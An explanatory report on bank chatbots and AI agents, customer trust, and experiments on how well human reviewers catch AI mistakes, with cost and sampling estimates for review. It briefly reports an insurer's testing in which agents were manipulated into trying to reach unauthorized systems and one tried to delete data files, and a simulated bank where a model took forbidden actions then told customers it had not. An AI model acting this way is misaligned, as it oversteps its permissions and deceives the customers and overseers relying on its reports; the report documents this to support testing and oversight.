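A bank should expect something similar for new staff, but perhaps not the same 15 percent. The chats were about software problems and lasted around 40 minutes, much longer than a typical chat about a card payment. GPT-3 was also far weaker than current models. And a reply that resolved the problem would count as a success even if it left out a required disclosure.

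### Approved answers for customers

Erica does not use a large language model. According to American Banker, it matches each request to one of more than 700 "intents", the bank's term for scripted answers and procedures. It is therefore quite limited in what it can write, but it can still set up a payment. If a customer types that they want to send a friend $20 for lunch, Erica finds the friend in the contact list, fills in the amount and a note, and asks the customer to confirm.

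Hari Gopalkrishnan, the bank's technology chief, told American Banker that the reasons for this design were cost and accuracy. Customers type short requests, so a large model would be "overkill". He also said the best models were about 98 percent free of hallucinations, which he considered too low for a bank. Erica has about two million interactions a day, so a 2 percent error rate could mean up to 40,000 wrong answers daily. The real number would be lower, because many interactions are alerts or spending summaries rather than answers to questions. Models have also improved since the interview, and the error rate for a narrow set of banking questions could be quite different from the general rate.

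If none of Erica's suggested questions fits, it offers related topics or contact with an employee by live chat, phone or appointment. The employee receives a transcript, and the customer does not have to prove their identity again. This should spare customers the "doom loops" that the CFPB heard about, if Erica offers the employee early enough. Erica cannot carry out some requests, such as cancelling a subscription, for which it can only show the customer how to contact the merchant.

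Bank of America (2026) counted 20.6 million users of its chatbot, Erica, and nearly 700 million interactions in 2025, or about 34 per user. Its executives have told investors that Erica does the work of 11,000 people. That claim is hard to assess because many of those interactions don't replace work that staff would have done. For example, few customers would have phoned the bank to ask whether their spending had gone up this month.

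A more useful measure is the containment rate, the share of inquiries a chatbot resolves without an employee. It is about 43 percent for CashPro Chat, the bank's corporate version. This rate can still overstate a chatbot's success, since a client who gives up and closes the window may count as contained. CashPro Chat starts by telling clients that it is not a live person, which the bank's lawyers asked for.

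Fargo uses a large language model only to understand the request. According to VentureBeat, software turns the customer's speech into text, and the bank's own systems remove personal information before Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 identifies what the customer wants and the relevant details, such as the type of account. Wells Fargo's systems then look up the account and do everything else. The model could still mistake one request for another, but it can't invent a fee, because it writes nothing that the customer reads.

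Wells Fargo's chatbot, Fargo, answers customers without an employee approving its replies. Wells Fargo (2026) announced in March that customers had interacted with it more than one billion times in less than three years. They use it to send money, pay bills, find routing numbers and check their spending. The bank did not include an error rate in the announcement.

### Assistants that answer in their own words

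American Banker reported around the start of 2026 that US banks with language-model assistants did not yet offer them to customers, because of the risk of errors. European banks have moved faster. ING gave some Dutch customers access to a generative chatbot in 2023. The consultancy McKinsey, which helped to build it, reported that in its first seven weeks the new chatbot helped 20 percent more customers avoid a long wait than the older one did.

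NatWest has expanded more gradually. Its chatbot, Cora, had 12.9 million conversations with retail customers in 2025, and NatWest Group reports that the number of "customer journeys" using generative AI rose from four to 21 that year. The bank does not say in what share of conversations a language model wrote the reply. It has also been testing a feature called Spending Chat with a limited group.

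NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow’s banking through technology* (February 2026) announced that 25,000 customers would get a new assistant inside Cora by the end of March. It runs on OpenAI's models and answers questions about recent spending. Answering a question about last month's restaurant bills does not require any power to act on the account, although NatWest calls the assistant "agentic". Spending is a sensible subject for a first trial because a mistake would be a wrong total, which customers could check against their statements.

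The bank's most striking result is difficult to use. National Technology News' *NatWest announces partnership with OpenAI* reports NatWest's claim that the generative features of Cora+, an earlier upgrade, improved customer satisfaction by 150 percent. If satisfaction means the share of customers who were satisfied, that share must have started at 40 percent or less, because a 150 percent increase from anything higher would exceed 100 percent. The improvement may be real, but its size could also reflect a poor starting point.

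### Agents that act on accounts

Of these banks, Lloyds plans to let its chatbot do the most. In November 2025, Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025) reported that employees were testing an assistant that could discuss a payment with the user, plan the steps and carry it out. The assistant is meant to cover spending, savings and investments, with mortgages to follow. Jones (2025), in *Lloyds Banking Group launches AI-powered financial assistant*, adds that it can refer customers to a human expert when they need one.

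Testing on 7,000 employees is a good way to find errors, because they know the products and can report a wrong answer without losing money. But they may phrase their requests more clearly than customers. An employee is likely to ask about a "standing order", which a customer might call "the thing that pays my landlord".

Lloyds planned to give the assistant to all its app customers during 2026, according to Financial IT's *Lloyds Banking Group Expects Over £100 Million in Value from Next-Generation AI* (2026). NatWest also plans to let customers report fraud and resolve cases by talking to Cora. These conversations would be harder to handle than questions about spending, because a customer who has just lost money may describe the fraud badly, and any misunderstanding gives the thief more time to move the money.

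Banks are warier of AI agents that customers bring themselves than of their own, partly because a bank can test its own software and limit which payments it makes. In its November terms, Wells Fargo reserves the right to block customers' agents.

### Two banks that brought people back

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. It took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologized, admitted it had not properly considered all its business needs, and let the 45 employees keep their jobs if they wished.

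The failure was in the forecast of call volume, and nobody published evidence that the bot gave wrong answers. Even the bank's figure looks like weak support for the cuts. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is about nine a day for each of the 45 workers, and a call center worker normally answers far more than that. This calculation is rough, since some of the 45 may have had other duties. A bot may also remove the easy calls and leave the long ones, so the workload falls by less than the number of calls.

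Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking license, reported in February 2024 that its OpenAI-based assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. This was two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and the company equated it to the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that the time to resolve a request had fallen from 11 minutes to under two.

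In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was lower quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It released no satisfaction score showing the decline, so outsiders can't tell how large it was or which customers it affected. Simple requests, such as a change of payment date, may have dominated the early average and hidden poor service for people with complicated disputes.

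Klarna added people for the cases that its assistant handled badly, a decision that many accounts exaggerate. The company kept the assistant running, and by late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents.

### How many customers use and trust them

Bank chatbots are common but not especially popular. Deloitte (2025) surveyed 2,027 US bank customers in January 2025 and found that 37 percent had never used a bank chatbot. Even for simple, routine questions, 74 percent preferred a person. Those who preferred the chatbot mostly liked its speed. Respondents generally rated their experiences as positive, but in PYMNTS's *72% of Consumers Say Personalization Shapes Where They Bank*, only 29 percent of customers were satisfied with chatbot support, compared with 60 percent for mobile apps. Different questions may explain some of the gap, and a customer can be happy with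 a quick answer about a balance but still dislike asking a chatbot for help.

People now ask general chatbots about money much more often. In a TD Bank survey of 2,500 consumers, 55 percent had asked AI for financial advice, up from 10 percent a year earlier, according to American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*. The size of the increase is somewhat uncertain because eMarketer's *Gen Zers use AI, but do they trust it for banking?* (2026) describes the same question more broadly, as using AI to help make financial decisions. Only 18 percent would trust AI to make financial recommendations independently.

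*Survey finds many bank customers use gen AI, but don’t trust it* (ABA Banking Journal, September 2026) covers a larger survey, in which Deloitte asked almost 2,600 US bank customers about generative AI tools from outside companies. Of those customers, 46 percent trusted the accuracy of the tools' banking recommendations, while 79 percent trusted information on banks' own websites. Neither figure measures trust in a bank's own chatbot.

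Customers have clearer views on AI agents. In the same survey, 83 percent said they would feel anxious if an agent acted on their finances without their approval, and 66 percent thought the risk of errors outweighed the benefits. Probably few of them have used such an agent, so their answers may change with experience. Among people who had used generative AI tools, 60 percent trusted the tools' accuracy, compared with 19 percent of those who had not. However, people who already trust the tools are also more likely to try them.

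*Is trust the banks' hidden advantage?*, by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, reports that more than 93 percent of survey respondents believed someone must verify what AI chatbots produce. This is strong evidence of support for verification in principle, but much weaker evidence that customers would wait until morning for an employee to check an answer about a $30 charge.

Surveys by banks also tend to find that customers want access to people. ABA Banking Journal's *Survey finds most consumers want to maintain bank branch access* (2026) summarizes a Santander survey in which US consumers wanted digital convenience but also access to people for complex issues and personal guidance. About 83 percent had more confidence in a digital bank that kept physical branches. Santander has an interest in promoting its branches, but Klarna's experience also suggests that customers want access to people.

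### Rules, technology, cost and customers' wishes

The rules limit chatbots most clearly in investment advice. In Britain, a firm that recommends a particular investment to a customer because of their circumstances is giving regulated advice, and must make sure it is suitable. General guidance has fewer requirements. Lloyds already offers AI investment guidance in the app of Scottish Widows, its pensions business, but Financial Planning Today reports that its simplified advice service will launch some time before 2030. A better language model could make suitable advice cheaper to provide, but it would not remove the legal difference between advice and guidance.

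Banks themselves set most of the limits on how chatbots handle everyday questions about accounts. No US rule stops Bank of America from using a language model to explain an overdraft charge, but its executives think the technology makes too many mistakes. That objection will weaken as models improve. Wells Fargo removes personal information before sending requests to Google's model, which is more than US privacy rules generally require.

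Bank of America has already paid for a chatbot that works, Erica, so it has less to gain from a language model than a bank starting from nothing. An analyst told American Banker that the bank had probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars connecting Erica to its data, although those connections would make an upgrade easier. At Klarna and Commonwealth Bank, by contrast, the hope of saving money encouraged managers to rely on automation more than the results justified.

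Customers want to confirm payments before the money moves, and some want to deal with an employee. Those wishes are the best reason to keep both human steps even if the technology becomes very accurate. Confirming a $20 payment takes a few seconds and lets the customer catch a wrong recipient or amount. Confirmation helps less when the customer cannot judge what they are approving, such as a transfer between two investment funds. The bank then still needs a person or system that can tell whether the chatbot chose well.

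## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI system's mistakes, but in some experiments they missed more than half. Most of this evidence comes from medicine and other fields outside finance. There appears to be no published figure for the share of faulty outputs that bank employees catch when they check a language model's writing. In 2026 some regulators argued that checking individual outputs is an inadequate control and that a bank should instead make someone responsible for the whole process. Others pressed banks to make sure that people still oversee the work.

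### Experiments with bankers

The most relevant experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports on 1,411 professionals recruited in Italy and Germany in 2023. Half worked in banking and half in human resources.

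In the lending half of the experiment, members of the public played the borrowers. Each received a loan, which an investment tripled, and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would repay well from details such as age, income and education. Each banker picked one borrower from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to what one of their chosen borrowers had repaid. Some bankers decided alone, while others saw recommendations from a "fair" model or from a "generic" one that also used gender and nationality. The researchers warned bankers who saw the generic model's recommendations that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

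Despite the warning, participants followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favored women, while those who used the generic model, which strongly favored men, discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

Participants often did not follow the models' advice, however. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although following either model would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues call this tendency to disregard a machine's advice algorithm aversion. Participants therefore lost most of the benefit of the advice, but their choices still reflected its discrimination.

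In interviews afterward, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Loan officers rarely get that feedback about refusals, because they can't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

The experiment tested scoring models, whose faulty recommendations could not be checked by looking up a fact, so it offers little evidence of how well a banker would spot an invented fee. It is evidence against the idea that adding a person to a biased system will remove the bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

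Bankers did better in a field experiment on investment advice, reported in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025). Customers of a large European savings bank received advice either from an AI system alone or from a banker who saw the system's advice and had the final say. The bankers did not make the advice worse. Customers were more likely to follow it when a banker was involved, especially on riskier investments, and they were better off as a result. They followed it more mostly because a person's involvement made it more appealing, rather than because they thought it was more accurate. If a banker approved bad advice without reading it, the same effect could lead more customers to act on it.

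### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong output, as when an analyst closes a money-laundering alert because a summary wrongly describes the deposits as normal. It can also stop a reviewer from looking for problems the software did not flag. Laziness is part of the reason, but the machine is also usually right, checking it takes effort, and an employee who disagrees may have to justify the delay.

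Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting an AI system's mistakes. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

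A good reviewer has to accept correct advice as well as reject incorrect advice, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) treats these as separate skills. If a bank only tells its staff to be more skeptical, they may reject more of the incorrect advice but also more of the correct advice. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, while people who used AI to create content tended to do better. This gives banks some reason to prefer a model that drafts a letter for an employee over one that recommends a decision for the employee to approve.

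### Rare faults and short deadlines

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools. They missed 16 percent when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. After many pictures without a tool, the volunteers gave up each search sooner.

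Reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as a model improves, though fewer errors can still get through overall. Suppose the same miss rates applied to 1,000 draft replies to customers. If 100 of the drafts were faulty, reviewers would let 16 through, but if a better model produced only ten faulty drafts, they would let three through. The danger is that the bank sees its staff approve nearly everything and gives the model riskier work, assuming that reviewers would stop a serious error.

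Reviewers may also put in less effort when they think the system is good. Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality to help them assess job applications. Those with the better system spent less time on each application and judged it less accurately than those with the weaker system.

Time pressure makes checking harder, but its effect varies. In a 2022 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people who had more time to consider a wrong AI prediction were less likely to stick with it. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* used time limits and financial incentives to pressure people sorting genuine reviews from spam. Some combinations of pressure and explanation improved their use of the AI's advice and others made it worse, so a bank can't assume that a bonus for accuracy will make up for a tight deadline.

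### Why fluent text is hard to check

A loan officer can check a number by finding it in the accounts. A paragraph takes longer to check because it may contain six claims, some only implied, and may also leave something out. An employee who doesn't understand a fee will often explain it vaguely or clumsily, which makes a reviewer slow down, but a language model can write a false explanation as smoothly as a true one. Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers but did not make the answers more accurate.

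The closest test of an employee approving a chatbot's draft comes from American medicine. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which the doctors could edit or discard. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. The sample was small and no real patients were at risk. But errors were far more common than a bank would tolerate, and reviewers might miss a larger share of them if they were rarer.

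Training does not stop reviewers from missing mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others, whose advice had no planted errors. They could consult other sources and ignore the advice.

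In a 2023 experiment that resembles back-office work at a bank, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a case with a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet pointed to the wrong answer, and the consultants had to read the notes carefully to find out why. About 84 percent of consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those using GPT-4. The loan officer who copied the furniture maker's "adjusted" cash flow made the same kind of mistake.

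### More explanation, worse judgment

Research from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority suggests that explaining how a system reached its result can hinder reviewers. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications, each with an algorithm's decision. Participants had to accept or challenge the decision and earned money for correct answers. They knew that the algorithm could make errors. In some cases it had used incorrect data, and in others its reasoning was flawed.

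One group saw a description of all the data available to the algorithm. A second saw which factors mattered to the decision, a third saw parts of both, and a fourth also saw the exact rule the algorithm applied. The description of the data worked best on average, but its effect depended on the type of error. It helped people notice when the algorithm had ignored something relevant, but made them worse at noticing incorrect data. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident judging its decisions but judged them less well on average.

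Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. A longer explanation may bury the error, and a rule may encourage people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of whether the rule makes sense. Both could affect a loan officer reviewing the case of the nurse whose six years at a hospital were recorded as eight months. The error was in one line of the input, and the scorecard applied its rule correctly, so an explanation of the rule would look reassuring.

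The participants were consumers, and professional reviewers may do better because they know what a normal application looks like. They also see far more than five applications, and nobody pays them for each error they find. A bank should test an explanation on its own reviewers, using cases with known errors, rather than rely on whether they say it is helpful.

### What raises the catch rate

Showing sources is one of the best-supported ways to help reviewers catch mistakes. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that participants relied less on a language model's wrong answers when those answers came with sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. An earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, in which 80 people checked factual claims, suggests keeping the source separate from the model's commentary. People who read only the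 model's explanation relied on it too much when it was wrong, and showing them both the explanation and retrieved passages worked no better than showing the passages alone. Neither experiment involved banking. For an overdraft reply, the equivalent would be showing the relevant line of the fee schedule beside each claim, without a paragraph on why the claim is correct.

Reviewers who record their own judgment first also rely less on the machine, sometimes even when it is right. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of making people think before accepting AI advice about meals, including having them decide before they saw it. Together, the three reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants disliked them. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested deciding first with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who committed to an answer first agreed with the AI less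 often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first suits a loan approval better than a drafted letter, because an employee who must write their own letter first gains little from the draft.

Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of visual search practice, with many targets and immediate feedback, helped people keep finding targets when these became rare again. Airports similarly add fake weapons to X-ray images. A bank could insert a wrong fee into some drafts, tell the reviewer afterward whether they caught it, and have software block any planted error from reaching a customer. Even if this didn't make reviewers more careful, the bank could measure their catch rate, which it can't do with real drafts because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers missed.

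The evidence for limiting volume is indirect, because no published trial appears to have capped the number of drafts per reviewer and measured what they caught. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied the reminders that medical software shows to American doctors and found that the chance of a doctor accepting a reminder fell by about 30 percent with each additional one in the same visit. Reminders differ from drafts, and the study did not assign the number of reminders at random, but the result suggests that people pay less attention to each item when they face more items.

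Reviewers also need the authority to reject an output, but that alone is not enough. Every participant in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues could overrule the model, and its discrimination still affected their choices. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), a researcher interviewed about a study of loan decisions said that performance improves when institutions set out when and how staff should override a model, instead of leaving this informal. The researcher also recommended checking which kinds of error become more or less common, since overrides that prevent some bad loans may also block some good ones.

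### The case for supervising the process

Results like these help explain why some officials have lost confidence in keeping a human in the loop. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, a Risk.net article from May 2026, reported that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) had warned that human oversight of individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as firms already did before they used AI. The FSB coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. An earlier version of the article named the International Organization of Securities Commissions instead of the FSB.

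FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, told a conference in Portugal in June that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic". Her point concerns how many actions people can approve, not how well they check the ones they see. Firms had raised similar doubts in roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) summarized in February. Several participants thought that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and that traditional model validation could not continue in its current form.

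One commenter on FINRA's proposal to stop requiring approval of brokerage messages wrote that when a model drafts ten thousand messages, reviewing any one of them is "theater". The commenter wanted firms to test a system before launch for faults the rules prohibit, monitor its live output, and have independent staff challenge it.

The argument is strongest for errors that repeat. If a chatbot retrieves last year's fee schedule, it may give thousands of customers the same wrong overdraft fee. Reviewers who read each reply would have to catch the error thousands of times, and each would have to know the new fee. An employee responsible for the process could replace the document once. The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues offers modest support for this approach, since removing gender from the model eliminated the gender gap and warning reviewers did not. But the nationality bias remained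 after that change, so someone still has to check the results.

### What the Financial Stability Board recommends

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June 10, does not go as far as the officials quoted in May. It proposes 12 practices for financial firms, the tenth of which is human oversight suited to the importance, risk and autonomy of each use. The FSB considers oversight effective only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It lists six common forms:

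| Form of oversight | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision | Approving a health insurance claim |
| AI in the loop | Stay in control while AI helps them monitor | Responding to automated alerts |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when needed | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer seems frustrated |
| Human in command | Set limits and decide how much autonomy to allow | Overseeing AI agents |
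| Kill switch | Stop or restrict the system | Disabling algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Hear a customer's appeal | Reconsidering a refused loan |

In the chatbot example, software that looks for frustration will alert an employee when a customer argues about a fee, but it may miss a customer who believes a wrong answer, thanks the chatbot and leaves. The FSB also suggests that people spot-check generated text, which could find some of these cases.

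The FSB's advice on reviewers fits the experiments well. It suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions and assessing whether their oversight is effective. For AI agents, it suggests investigating reviewers who approve everything without changes, as well as patterns of overrides that point to a deeper problem with the agent. These investigations would help a firm notice both automation bias and algorithm aversion. But the FSB sets no minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch, and a firm could follow the advice without ever measuring that share.

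None of this is binding. The FSB (2026) strongly encouraged boards and senior managers to refer to the practices, but did not intend them as an international standard. The GFMA (2026), a trade association for global financial markets, asked that they not become prescriptive rules. The final report came out on October 15. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary, with additions on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. In one of its case studies, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems they were not authorized to use. One agent tried to delete data files. A reviewer who read only the agents' written answers would probably have missed this, which is a good reason to test the system as well.

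### Why some outputs still need a person

Making someone responsible for the process does not stop the chatbot from sending a harmful message. Suppose a customer writes that they have lost their job, and the chatbot wrongly replies that the bank cannot change their payment plan. An executive may learn of the problem from next month's error figures and correct the instructions, but by then the customer may have missed a payment or taken out an expensive loan elsewhere. A reviewer who knew the hardship policy could have prevented this by checking the reply before it was sent.

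A well-run process can also produce an unjustified decision. In a *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation*, Devin argues that governance, monitoring and human oversight are necessary but do not always show why it was right to rely on a particular output. Devin wants firms to be able to show this for important decisions. The refusal of the nurse's application is an example. Even if the lender had tested its scorecard thoroughly, monitored it every week and made an executive responsible for it, the application would still have contained the wrong length of employment. To find the error, someone had to compare the application with the employment contract.

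European supervisors pressed for human oversight in the same month that the officials questioned it. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026), the European Banking Authority was meeting national authorities to make sure bankers adequately oversaw processes that AI increasingly handles. The authority's concerns included repetitive back-office work, where a bank might be most tempted to remove people.

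The two sides agree more than their language suggests. The commenter who dismissed individual review as theater also wanted a person to see high-risk messages, such as claims about investment performance. The FSB suggests approval by one or two people when an agent makes a transaction above a certain value. The experiments show that reviewers make mistakes, but they don't show that process supervision would catch more, because neither side has compared the two approaches on the same bank work.

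Reviewers miss mistakes, which is a reason to give them fewer and more important things to check. An employee who approves 30 large transfers a day has time to call each customer and confirm the recipient's account number, and the bank may be unable to recover money sent to a thief. If the employee instead approves 3,000 fee explanations a day, there are less than ten seconds for each, but the bank can usually refund a customer who received a wrong one.

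## How much review is enough, and can machines do part of it?

Where the law lets a bank decide how much to review, review is enough when catching one more error would cost more than the harm it prevents. For most chatbot answers, a bank reaches that point long before a person has read them all. Machines can do part of the review. They check figures and dates well and are fairly useful for choosing which answers people should read, but they often miss bad reasoning and breaches of financial rules.

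### The errors that get through

Suppose a chatbot gives N answers a day and a share e of them contain a harmful error. People review some of the answers. If a share s of the errors falls in the reviewed set, and reviewers catch a share c of those, the number of errors that get through is

N × e × (1 − s × c)

The formula assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch and add none of their own.

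Take a bank with 100,000 answers a day and a harmful error rate of 0.5 percent, which makes 500 errors. Its reviewers spend 30 seconds on each answer and catch 80 percent of the errors they see. (All these inputs are illustrative.) Reviewing everything takes about 833 hours a day and lets 100 errors through. If the bank reviews only the riskiest tenth, and that tenth holds 70 percent of the errors, the work takes about 83 hours and lets 220 through. Both results get worse as the catch rate falls:

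| Catch rate | Errors through: no review | Errors through: riskiest tenth (83 hours) | Errors through: everything (833 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 220 | 100 |
| 60% | 500 | 290 | 200 |
| One third | 500 | 383 | 333 |

The lowest rate is roughly what American doctors managed when they checked drafted replies to patients. At the highest rate, full review takes 750 more hours than reviewing a tenth and stops 120 more errors, or about one for every six extra hours. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, stopping each of those errors costs $250. That is good value for an error that would have led someone to miss a mortgage payment, but poor value for a misquoted $30 fee that the bank could refund. If reviewers catch a third of errors, the cost rises to $600 per error.

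Reviewers may also be less alert when they read everything, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Only one answer in 200 is wrong in the full set, compared with about one in 29 in the riskiest tenth. If reading everything lowered the catch rate from 80 to 56 percent, full review would miss 220 errors, as many as reviewing only the riskiest tenth at 80 percent. But even good reviewers can't catch errors in answers that aren't selected for review. If they caught every error in the riskiest tenth, the 150 errors outside it would still reach customers.

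### Can software find the riskiest tenth?

By sampling unreviewed answers, a bank can test whether its software puts 70 percent of the errors in the reviewed tenth. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) proves that the error rate among unreviewed answers is e × (1 − s) / (1 − b), where b is the share of answers that people review. In the example, this is about 0.17 percent, or one answer in 600. If the bank instead finds errors in one of every 250 unreviewed answers, the reviewed tenth holds only 28 percent of the errors, and about 388 errors get through each day instead of 220.

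*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested this kind of selection on three small language models' answers to questions about company filings. Software ranked the answers by various warning signs, including patterns in the models' internal calculations. The tenth ranked riskiest contained between 18 and 27 percent of the errors. The better rankings were close to the limit, because 30 to 40 percent of all the answers were wrong and a tenth of the answers could therefore contain no more than about a third of the errors. The result neither confirms nor rules out 70 percent for a chatbot that is seldom wrong.

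A medical example suggests a more modest saving. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), clinicians checked a model's reading of cancer patients' treatment histories. They had to check 44.6 percent of cases to bring the remaining error rate down to 5 percent when software chose the order, compared with 81.9 percent when the order was random.

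The answers most likely to be wrong are not always the best ones to review, because some are hard for a reviewer to correct. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) score each answer by multiplying the chance that it is wrong by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then dividing by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review only a fifth. Ranking by the score found about as many wrong answers as ranking by risk alone, but reviewers could have corrected about 102 of those it found from the available evidence, compared with 43 of those found by risk alone.

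However, the score also left more of the serious errors unread, because those were often harder to correct. A bank should probably give ease of correction less weight, because an employee who cannot correct a reply about a hardship plan can still stop it and call the customer.

### Sampling after the fact

A bank can also estimate its chatbot's error rate by reading a random sample of answers that customers have already received. If n random answers contain no errors, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. At an error rate of p, the chance that n random answers contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. To show that the rate is under 0.1 percent, the bank therefore has to read about 3,000 answers and find no errors, which takes 25 hours at 30 seconds per answer.

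A good chatbot can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.05 percent, a sample of 3,000 answers will have no errors only about 22 percent of the time. After finding one error, the bank needs about 4,700 answers in total, with no second error, to support the same claim. It must not discard the first sample and keep drawing new ones until one has no errors, since almost any chatbot would pass eventually.

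A sample can also look clean because reviewers missed errors. If they catch 80 percent of errors, 3,000 apparently clean answers show only that the true error rate is below 0.125 percent. If they catch a third, the limit rises to 0.3 percent. Since nobody is waiting for these answers, reviewers can take more than 30 seconds and open the customer's account. Rare topics need their own samples. If one conversation in 1,000 is about losing a job, a general sample of 3,000 will contain about three of them, far too few to show that the chatbot handles such customers well.

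After changing its model or prompt, a bank needs a fresh sample to review, even if it repeated its tests before launch, because the old sample describes a system that no longer exists. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four language models in a simulated bank and varied only the software around them. One version put the whole rulebook in the prompt, while another made the model search for the relevant rule. One model handled between 82.1 and 93.6 percent of cases correctly, depending on the version, while another hardly changed. A bank can't tell in advance how much such changes will affect its own model.

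Huyut's experiment also shows that the review sample has to include the log of what the system did, as well as the conversation. In 26 percent of rule violations, the model took a forbidden action and then told the customer that it had not. A reviewer who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

Sampling finds harm too late to prevent it. A sample of 3,000 from one day's 100,000 answers would include about 15 of the 500 errors, and all 500 customers would already have read their wrong answers. If reviewers find an outdated fee schedule in the sample, the bank can search for everyone affected and refund them. But it often cannot help a customer who missed a legal deadline because of the chatbot's answer.

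### Automated checks, step by step

Software can check every answer before the customer sees it. Suppose a chatbot drafts this reply: "Your card payment took your account $12 below zero, so we charged you $30. We guarantee a refund if you ask within 60 days." A bank could run four checks on this draft.

**1. Fixed rules.** A simple program compares the $12 and the $30 with the account and the fee schedule, and searches for forbidden words such as "guarantee". It costs little to run and gives the same result every time, but it would miss a promise worded differently, such as "you'll definitely get it back". *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compared an automatic checker of financial figures with human judgments on 50 samples. The checker missed 1.1 percent of obvious inventions but 46.6 percent of errors in the size of a figure. It also raised false alarms on 13 percent of sound answers,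 mostly because it did not recognize correct figures written in a form such as "$5 million".

Ordinary programs are also better than language models at counting days. In Huyut's simulated bank, customers could withdraw from a loan within 14 days of signing. The models handled about 70 percent of these cases correctly with every version of the surrounding software. A program given the right dates can do the subtraction correctly every time.

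**2. Comparison with source documents.** A language model checks each claim in the reply against the bank's documents. Here it should find nothing to support the promised refund. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, tested a checker of this type on 4,086 answers about company filings. It judged 80.2 percent correctly, missing 6.8 percent of wrong numbers and 38.2 percent of reasoning errors. An improved version judged 95.6 percent correctly, but it had access to the right answer, which a bank would not have for a customer's new question.

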